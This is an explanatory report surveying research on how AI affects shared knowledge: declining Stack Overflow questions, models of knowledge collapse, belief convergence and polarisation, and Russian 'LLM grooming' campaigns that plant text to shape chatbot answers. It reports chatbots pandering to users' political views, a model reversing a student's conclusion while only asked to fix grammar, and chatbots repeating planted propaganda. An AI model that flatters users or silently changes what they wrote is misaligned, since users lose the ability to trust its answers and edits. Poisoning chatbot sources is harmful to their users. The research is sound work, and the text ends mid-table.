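K(next) = 0.8K + 0.2 with effort, or 0.8K without it

People make an effort only when K × (1 − AI accuracy) is greater than 0.3.

| AI accuracy | Starting K | K × (1 − accuracy) | K in the next three periods |
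|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.76, 0.81, 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.32, 0.26 |

When the AI's accuracy is 0.5, knowledge (K) recovers if it starts above 0.6 and decays if it starts below that, so two communities with the same AI can end up in opposite states. At accuracy 0.7 or higher, even a community that starts at K = 1 stops making an effort.

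### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, has lost nearly all its new questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these figures from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
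| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

AI can't be the only cause, because questions had already fallen by 47% from their peak when ChatGPT appeared. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and found a fall of about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reviews their study.

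Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. They found that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the trend in the two years before it.

Easy questions on popular topics declined the most. In a sample of questions about Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. This is somewhat reassuring, because one more beginner's question about a popular topic probably adds little to shared knowledge.

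But these are shares of a shrinking total, and the site has lost most of its difficult questions too. If 15% of questions in November 2022 were advanced, there were about 16,000 advanced questions that month, nearly four times the number of questions of any kind in December 2025.

It has also received fewer answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) reports that people who mainly answered questions wrote far fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, although they asked roughly as many questions as before.

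#### A different result on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The increase could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

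Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found that different kinds of community had often drifted apart even then, by as much as other researchers attribute to AI. Some of the early 25% fall on Stack Overflow could therefore be drift, but drift of that size can't easily explain the near-total loss of questions since then.

The Reddit result may not describe later behaviour, because few people were using chatbots in early 2023. In 2024 and 2025, the number of posts in the advice communities, relative to the hobby communities, was 24% higher than before ChatGPT. But by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and added AI summaries to its search results, so the cause of that rise is unclear.

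#### Has the knowledge gone or moved?

A Stack Overflow executive argues that people who predict the site's death mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the loss of that knowledge (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'*, 2026). Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning programmers once shared publicly may now take place in private chats and company wikis. An AI developer that trains on those chats could recover some of it, but other programmers still could not read it or correct its mistakes.

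Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in the fields where people have stopped contributing, as it should if AI depends on a shrinking stock of shared knowledge. This prediction goes beyond the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the AI's precision stays fixed and its advice becomes useless only because general knowledge is missing.

So far, programming does not fit the prediction, since AI has become much better at it even though people have largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. But programming may be an unusually favourable case, because an AI system can run a program to see whether it works, and so learn without a human answer. Medical or legal advice is much harder to test this way.

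### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that AI has reduced editing is much weaker. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8% from the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed the decline on generative AI and AI search summaries.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affected visits to Wikipedia. They compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Google introduced the summaries in the US in May 2024, but most German and French readers did not have them until 2025. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German versions and 4.8% relative to the French.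 Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, so the effect on readers who had the summaries was probably larger.

The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits to Wikipedia will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. But Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* and found little evidence that generative AI had changed the long-term trends.

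Those trends include a growing reliance on fewer people. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Henner, a former chair of the foundation's board, reports that monthly user registrations fell 36% between 2016 and 2025, while edits rose 37%. Much of this period came before chatbots, and Henner doubts that AI is the main reason Wikipedia has lost readers.

The contrast between Wikipedia and Stack Overflow fits the model's central idea. People post programming questions because they need help, so a chatbot that helps them removes the reason to post. Wikipedia's editors mostly write for other people, so a chatbot does not remove their reason to write so directly.

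### Would people stop contributing?

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and makes an effort only for their own benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts who work to preserve knowledge and pass it on. The title refers to a theory in anthropology that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped provide for younger relatives. If such experts add to general knowledge every period regardless of AI, zero general knowledge is no longer a steady state.

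This is a good objection to predictions of total collapse, and Wikipedia's committed editors seem to be people of this kind. It is weaker against predictions of serious decline, because a small contribution may sustain only a small stock of knowledge. Also, if AI does the work through which beginners learn, fewer of them will become the experts Robbins has in mind.

The model leaves out status and curiosity, which also motivate people, but AI may weaken these motives too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Han and colleagues suggest that people may lose the desire to help others once AI can do it instead.

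Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. They expect it to vary widely, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. The elasticity can't be inferred from Stack Overflow's decline, because a programmer can work as hard as before without posting anything. A self-reinforcing collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which is such a drastic response that collapse seems unlikely in professions with strict training requirements. Gradual erosion remains possible there because it can happen at a lower elasticity.

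People might also start learning for themselves again when AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI, which also learns from the population. In models of this kind, easy copying can leave people no better off in the long run, because fewer people check whether old knowledge still holds. The simulated people avoided this problem when they could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. Real people would first have to notice the failure, and the experiments with planted errors suggest they often don't.

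### What if AI makes the discoveries?

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

Acemoglu and colleagues address this possibility in an extension on "synthetic data", their term for information that AI generates without human effort. They add an amount S to the equation for general knowledge:

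1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + hNe + S) + D

General knowledge can no longer fall to zero, and a larger S raises both the lowest and the highest steady states. More precise AI advice still lowers both.

The size of S matters a great deal. Suppose D = 1, so that X can never exceed 1, and people make no effort at all. The equation then gives these steady states:

| AI's contribution each period (S) | General knowledge without human effort (X) |
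|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.92 |

If AI discovers enough, a community could therefore stay close to its maximum even if people stopped contributing.

The extension addresses only part of the objection because it keeps S fixed while AI advice improves. The same advances could also make AI better at research. Kallel and El Louadi propose an equation in which AI's contribution depends on its accuracy. General knowledge could then rise as AI improves, provided that AI's discoveries outweigh the human effort it displaces.

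Mathematics may already be such a case, because a computer can check a formal proof. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can create real novelty where such checking is possible, but they think their basic assumption is more reasonable where checking is slow or costly. Someone has to observe and report how a new disease affects patients or how courts are applying a new law, because an AI can't work these things out from old text alone.

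Even in mathematics, a proof can be valid without people understanding it. The STOC organisers, for example, have expressed concern about authors who cannot explain their own results. Other AI systems could build on a proof that nobody has explained, but people would benefit less from it until someone did.

### Making AI advice less precise

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could protect general knowledge by making AI advice deliberately less precise. In the model, a regulator adds random noise to the advice, which reduces its precision to

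effective precision = 1 / (1/A + 1/n)

where n is the precision of the noise. A smaller n means more noise.

For a community in danger of collapse, the policy has two phases. The regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people rebuild general knowledge, and later allows it up to a permanent limit. The toy version shows why the first phase can be necessary. Suppose AI accuracy is 0.8 and K has fallen to 0.51. Limiting accuracy to 0.5 would fail, because people make an effort at that accuracy only if K is at least 0.6. If the regulator switched the AI off for one period, people would make an effort and K would rise to 0.61, just enough to sustain effort under the limit. If K had already fallen below 0.3, even switching the AI off would not help.

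The obvious drawback of adding noise is worse advice. Suppose the AI's advice has a precision, A, of 4 and the regulator adds noise that also has a precision of 4, reducing the effective precision to 2. Someone who relies on the advice alone then has an 84% chance of getting advice close enough to be useful, down from 95%. In medicine, that could mean 11 more patients in every hundred receiving poor advice.

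People would also lose all the benefits of AI during the first phase. Acemoglu and colleagues call the policy optimal by a measure that counts only average welfare in the very long run, so it excludes losses during a temporary ban, however severe.

The limit would also be difficult to set, because the right level depends on the elasticity, which is unknown, and on how much AI discovers. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that an international limit would be hard to define and enforce. They consider rules for particular professions more realistic.

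Better pooling of human knowledge avoids this trade-off. In the model, it increases long-run welfare whenever a community can sustain its general knowledge, without making anyone's advice worse.

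## Do people and AI systems together narrow or split what a society believes?

Developers train chatbots on human text. People increasingly write with the help of chatbots and adopt some of their answers and phrases, and what they write next becomes training material for later models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this as a behavioural feedback loop and says its long-run effects are unknown.

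Researchers have predicted that the loop between people and AI systems could make beliefs more alike, because millions of people consult a few similar models. They have also predicted that it could split beliefs, because chatbots adapt to each user and may give different groups different answers.

### Model collapse, an early version of the worry

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had produced. The models got worse with each generation, and rare material disappeared first, a decline the researchers called model collapse.

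Suppose one text in a collection of 100 expresses a rare view. A model learns from the collection and writes 100 new texts, each with a 1% chance of expressing that view. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If none do, and the next model learns only from the new texts, the view is lost for good. If the developer instead adds the new texts to the old ones, the original text expressing the view remains in the collection.

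Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the second approach later in 2024. When they kept the human data and added synthetic data to it, errors stopped building up and the models did not collapse. The web is closer to this case, since most of its pages still have no AI text.

Keeping old human data protects the model, but it doesn't make people's new writing independent of AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that filtering out synthetic text, or paying people to write new text, assumes that AI has not already influenced the writers. Someone who types every word may still be repeating a chatbot's opinion.

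### Counting one signal twice

Suppose Ana estimates that 100 people attended a march, and Ben estimates 200. If both are equally reliable, the best combined estimate is 150. Ana posts her figure online, and a chatbot is trained on it. Ben reads Ana's post, then asks the chatbot, which also answers 100. He thinks he has three independent estimates and averages them to get 133. He has counted Ana's estimate twice, and he is more confident in the result than he should be. If Ben posts his average and a later model is trained on it, Ana's estimate will influence that model through Ben's figure as well.

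Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this kind of repetition mathematically. Two of them also wrote the paper on knowledge collapse. In their model, everyone starts with one honest but imprecise estimate, and no new information arrives. At each step, people and the AI update as follows:

new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people one listens to + β × AI's answer

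new AI answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's current beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ is how slowly the AI updates. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, which would ideally be the simple average of all the original estimates. The "learning gap" is the distance between that shared belief and the average.

The population consists of a majority and a minority, and people listen mostly to their own group. This gives the majority's estimates too much influence even without AI, because the minority hears much more from the majority than the majority hears from the minority.

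The table shows the results of these equations for a majority twice as large as the minority, when people are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's estimates should have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but without AI they have 76%. The AI gives each group a weight proportional to its size.

| Who relies on the AI | Majority's influence, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Majority's influence, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
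|---|---|---|
| Both groups (β = 0.2) | 72% | 69% |
| Mostly the minority (β = 0.8, majority 0.05) | 79% | 72% |
| Mostly the majority (β = 0.8, minority 0.05) | 63% | 66% |

The slow AI brings the majority's influence closer to 67% in every row, but the fast AI moves it further away when its users are mostly from the minority. Minority members start repeating the AI's answer, so when the AI next learns from them, their answers reflect less of what they originally knew. A slow AI retains more of what people believed before they began copying it and each other.

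Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for fairly segregated populations. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of segregation and AI use they consider, though some choices do if it updates more slowly. Fast updating can still help learning in particular cases, as it does in two rows of the table.

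The advantage of slow updating also depends on the assumption that nothing new happens. During an epidemic, an AI that still reflected last year's beliefs could be worse than one that had repeated a few current beliefs too often.

#### One AI or several

A second version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. For example, a fishing town knows about fish stocks, and a farming town knows about soil. Each topic has its own local aggregator, such as a town newspaper or a specialised AI model, which gets its information from the town that knows the topic. People in that town rely on it more than outsiders do. In the model, these local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none.

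Replacing separate AIs with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for every topic, so giving a fishing town more weight improves the AI's answers about fish but worsens its answers about soil.

This conclusion depends on the AI weighting people's views the same way on every topic. An AI that could identify who knew about each topic could give more weight to fishers on fish and to farmers on soil, and today's chatbots may be able to do some of this. The argument is strongest where expertise is hard to recognise from text, or where the people who know most write little online.

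### Can a false belief lock itself in?

In the model of Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people keep making new observations, so they have a chance to correct their mistakes. They also consult an AI that learns from their beliefs, but they treat its answer as independent evidence. The group becomes confident in a false belief when

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

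A trust level of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, trust levels slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough for copies of old beliefs to multiply faster than new evidence accumulates.

The condition for lock-in is harder to meet than it looks. If the AI divided its trust among 100 people, with a trust level of 0.01 for each, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for a belief to lock in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and add that fact-checking and AI knowledge that does not come from people would also work against lock-in.

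They then simulated the loop with 100 LLM agents that repeatedly consulted an LLM "authority" about four controversial topics. The authority's only information was what the agents believed. On every topic, the agents' beliefs converged near one extreme. But the agents received no new evidence, and LLMs playing people may conform more readily than people do.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically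 significant amount.

A narrower range of messages can also mean people started using the chatbot for different tasks. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

### Writing and ideas become more alike

The evidence of narrowing is much stronger for what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use an LLM, 27 had it write much of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

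People chose how much to use the LLM, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers gave three LLMs 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and varied, while the LLMs' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, toward support for self-driving cars.

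This happened even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

Similar changes may affect how scientists judge one another's work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, one that a detector classified as human and one it classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and focused less on whether a paper was clear or significant. Because the reviews covered the same papers, differences in the papers' quality can't explain the gap.

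Experiments on creative work also find that AI can help each person while making the group's work less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (2026) describes another, by Anderson and colleagues, in which each ChatGPT user produced more ideas, but ChatGPT suggested similar ideas to different people.

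How much variety is lost depends on which part of the work people hand over to AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied metaphors that people wrote with different kinds of AI help. Variety fell mostly where AI supplied the ideas. Groups whose members had different native languages kept their advantage in variety when people came up with the ideas themselves.

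Not all of this narrowing damages knowledge. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages are fading from research abstracts, which may make papers easier to read without changing their findings. Sourati and colleagues, whose analysis of 880,000 texts is described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, found that LLMs made style more uniform but preserved the core content. Narrowing is more serious when people stop considering some explanations or solutions, because they cannot discover that one of those would have worked better.

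Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect market pressure to counteract some of this, since companies that want AI to make scientific discoveries need models that produce varied ideas. They think this pressure will be weaker in government, law and routine conversations, where people often prefer safe and consistent language.

### Do opinions converge too?

An AI can move a population toward one opinion if it gives everyone a similar answer and enough people accept it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave their opinions and then read an AI response that agreed with them half the time. Afterwards, they agreed with the AI 65.2% of the time. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a Cornell study in which biased AI shifted people's views even when researchers warned them about the bias.

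Different companies' models may also shift people's opinions in the same direction. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The models had very similar effects on opinion, and these effects tended to match the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens had studied the same proposals and discussed them with one another and with experts. A shared shift can therefore come from learning relevant facts and isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

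But people's opinions did not converge. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed (+0.03 points), whereas deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.31 points.

The best evidence for convergence is the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, described earlier, in which an ordinary chatbot brought opposing decisions closer together. The effect was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed the opposite effect. The convergence was larger when the chatbot stated more facts and gave more opposing arguments, which suggests people were learning from it. But most of the tasks were not political, and people may have been more willing to change their minds about an investment than about immigration.

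### The case for splitting

Chatbots could instead split a society's beliefs, because they tend to agree with their users. If a chatbot agrees with one person that vaccines are safe and with another that they are dangerous, both may become more confident in their opposite beliefs. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which a person suggests an idea, the AI agrees, and the person returns with a bolder version. In this model, even a perfectly rational person can become confident in a false belief.

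*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether chatbots adapt to their users' political views. LLMs played users with various political outlooks, which they never stated directly, and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. No people took part, so the test could not show whether the conversations would have changed anyone's beliefs.

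Experiments show that chatbots that agree strongly enough with people can make their political attitudes more extreme. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that explicitly sycophantic chatbots had this effect but standard ones did not. They attribute the change mainly to the one-sided facts the chatbots gave. Flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. The 3,285 participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

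Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to splitting. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. But the comments became less toxic and hostile.

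Wang and colleagues found that comments likely to involve AI tended to echo the post they answered. This strengthened agreement among people on the same side and softened disagreement between sides. The first effect was larger, so polarisation grew. The growth was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed more signs of AI.

This study measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a mildly liberal comment may post a strongly liberal one without changing their mind. The researchers also had to infer AI use from features such as a comment's length and predictability. Other changes on Reddit may also have contributed to the results, although several checks made this seem less likely.

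### How both can happen

Suppose two neighbours disagree about rent control and ask the same chatbot to help them write to the city council. Their letters may share a structure, a polite tone and the same three considerations, but reach opposite conclusions. A researcher who compared the wording would find convergence, even if polling the neighbours would show that each had become more certain.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also think framing can converge while individual beliefs harden. They consider shared framing especially hard to correct because competitors can object to a newspaper's misleading account, but not to one a chatbot gives in private.

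A chatbot can also adapt to its users' views and still moderate them. If two people's views are at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that presents a position of 3 to the first and 7 to the second is adapting to each of them, but both answers are closer to the middle than the users' own views. This may explain why *AI Pandering* found chatbots adapting to users' politics, while Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. He tested what the chatbots said but did not measure people's beliefs afterwards.

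Whether people then move closer together depends partly on whether the chatbot replaces partisan posts or conversations with people who disagree.

The evidence for convergence is strongest in writing and ideas, where several experiments have found it and real documents show similar changes. There is less evidence that AI makes beliefs converge, and it comes mostly from single conversations. The evidence that AI splits beliefs is weaker still, because the clearest effects come from chatbots instructed to flatter people.

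These experiments may miss the conditions most likely to cause a split. A chatbot with long-term memory could adapt to a user's politics over years, but most participants talked with a model that had no earlier conversations with them to draw on. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people chatbots with or without long-term memory, then tracking both their writing and their beliefs for a year.

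## How do the pathways strengthen or weaken one another?

In a single conversation, a chatbot can flatter someone, give them thirty facts and save them from looking anything up. Researchers have mostly studied these effects one at a time, so they know much less about how each one changes the others.

Below, a link between two pathways counts as tested if researchers have measured its effect directly, partly tested if they have measured only some of its steps, and conjectured if it rests on argument.

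### Many claims and little checking (partly tested)

AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, and people often accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. These tendencies should strengthen each other, because more claims take longer to check. If each claim takes two minutes to check, a user would need 74 minutes to check the 37 claims in an average conversation with an unrestricted AI, and 24 minutes to check the 12 claims in one with the slowed version.

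The closest test is the experiment by Jones and colleagues with an assistant that was always wrong. The assistant persuaded people less than half as often when they learned the right answer after each conversation. But those people were given the answers without having to look for them, and the experiment did not vary the number of claims.

A full test would vary both things at once. The numbers in this example are invented, and show how far a chatbot might move people toward a false belief, in points:

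| | Checking is easy | Checking is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Few claims | 4 | 5 |
| Many claims | 6 | 12 |

Adding claims increases the harm by 2 points when checking is easy and by 7 when checking is impossible. The 5-point difference is the interaction, the part of the harm that neither cause would produce alone.

A long list of claims also gives a checker more chances to catch a dishonest persuader. If 11 of the 37 claims are false, someone who checks three at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one false claim. If finding one makes them doubt the rest, a few minutes of checking could undo much of the persuasion.

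### Agreement, trust and checking (partly tested)

People may trust an agreeable chatbot more and so may check its answers less. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the effect on trust, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful.

The evidence that trust reduces checking is weaker. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong answers, but this correlation doesn't show that trust was the cause.

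CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that other features of chatbots add to the effect: they write fluently and confidently, give one answer where a search engine gives many, and use phrases such as "I think" that encourage people to treat them as human. However, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have not yet established that human-like design causes people to keep handing over mental work.

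Evidence that a chatbot's flattery makes people more trusting, and that trusting people check less, does not prove that flattery makes people check less. Suppose flattery makes 20 out of 100 people more trusting, but 15 of those 20 never checked answers anyway. At most five people would check less. Researchers could test the link directly by giving people either an agreeable or a candid chatbot, planting errors in its answers and counting how many each group catches.

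The link could also grow stronger over time, because people who check less may become worse at checking. CFG describes research on software developers learning a new programming language. Those who had AI write their code understood the language less well and struggled to identify errors.

### A flood of content and reliance on AI summaries (mostly conjectured)

If AI-generated pages made search results tiresome to read, people might turn to AI summaries instead, and so come to depend on a few companies' models.

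There is some evidence for the shift away from websites. AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that 60% of searches now end without a click. Marchal and colleagues observe that LLMs often replace traditional search.

None of this shows that the flood caused the shift. People may read the summaries because they are convenient and Google puts them at the top of the page. Researchers could test this by adding machine-made pages to some people's search results and seeing whether those people start asking chatbots more often.

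Even if the flood drives people to AI, they may not end up with more false beliefs. In NPR's test, chatbots rejected foreign propaganda more often than search engines did. People who switched from search engines to chatbots could make fewer mistakes, but more of them would make the same ones because they would rely on the same few models. Those models would also become a more valuable target for anyone who wanted to plant false information.

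### Planted text in chatbot answers (tested, but its size is disputed)

The best-known attempt to plant such information is by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model. The network had more than 190 sites at the time and published over 3.6 million articles that year. Its main purpose seems to have been to influence AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

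Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers if a developer includes it in the model's training data, or if the chatbot finds it through a web search and bases its answer on it. Ridl reports that the Pravda sites are designed to rank highly in searches, and that VIGINUM found links to them inserted systematically into Wikipedia articles, which can make the sites look more authoritative.

#### NewsGuard's audits and the reply

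NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that a Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*), debunked them in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*). Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, a pro-Russian propagandist, who told a conference in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

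NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news from many sources. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating such claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Much of that rise occurred because chatbots had stopped declining questions. Leaving out declined questions raises the 2024 figure to 26% (18 of every 69 answers), so by that measure the rate rose by about a third.

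*LLMs grooming or data voids?* instead attributes the Pravda results to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about such a topic, a chatbot may use a Pravda article because it finds nothing better.

To test this, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each from two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

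The citations depended on the kind of question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found mainly in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism seems to conflict with NewsGuard's published breakdown, which has a separate category for debunked claims. The study is small, and its 13 questions can't represent everything people ask.

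The two explanations can also both be true. Someone who invents an event creates a data void, because no reliable source will have covered it, and can then fill the void with articles. If planting works only where there is a data void, that mainly limits how often it works, since most people rarely ask about topics that reliable sources haven't covered. NewsGuard (2025) similarly reported that in its June 2025 audit, reliable information on breaking news was often scarce or slower to appear than false claims.

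#### Newer and larger tests

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even on questions about propaganda narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the propaganda. The rate was lower on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

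GDI deliberately tested the worst case by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated about 70% of the contested claims. Of the claims they repeated, Mistral presented 48% as true and Claude 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers on the contested claims.

One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes found no evidence for the claim, sometimes repeated it with a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation.

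GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. The blocked sites almost disappeared from its sources, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The test was small, but it suggests that a planted claim can reach a chatbot through other sites once it has spread.

Two other tests fall between these extremes. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% refuted them. The research group ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of their answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. Odessa Journal reports that the share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative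 ones.

#### A language gap

The data-void explanation does not fit every result. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and found that sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared most often on well-documented topics. These sources appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

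Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore think the cause was mainly how the assistants choose sources, rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

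Data voids may depend on language as well as subject, because a topic can be well documented in Latvian and English but have few independent sources in Russian. The study also suggests that citations of state media are a poor measure of false answers, because an assistant can take a correct election date from a state news agency.

| Test | What the questions covered | Supported a false claim or propaganda | Cited Russian or other hostile-state sources |
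|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by Pravda | 33% | – |
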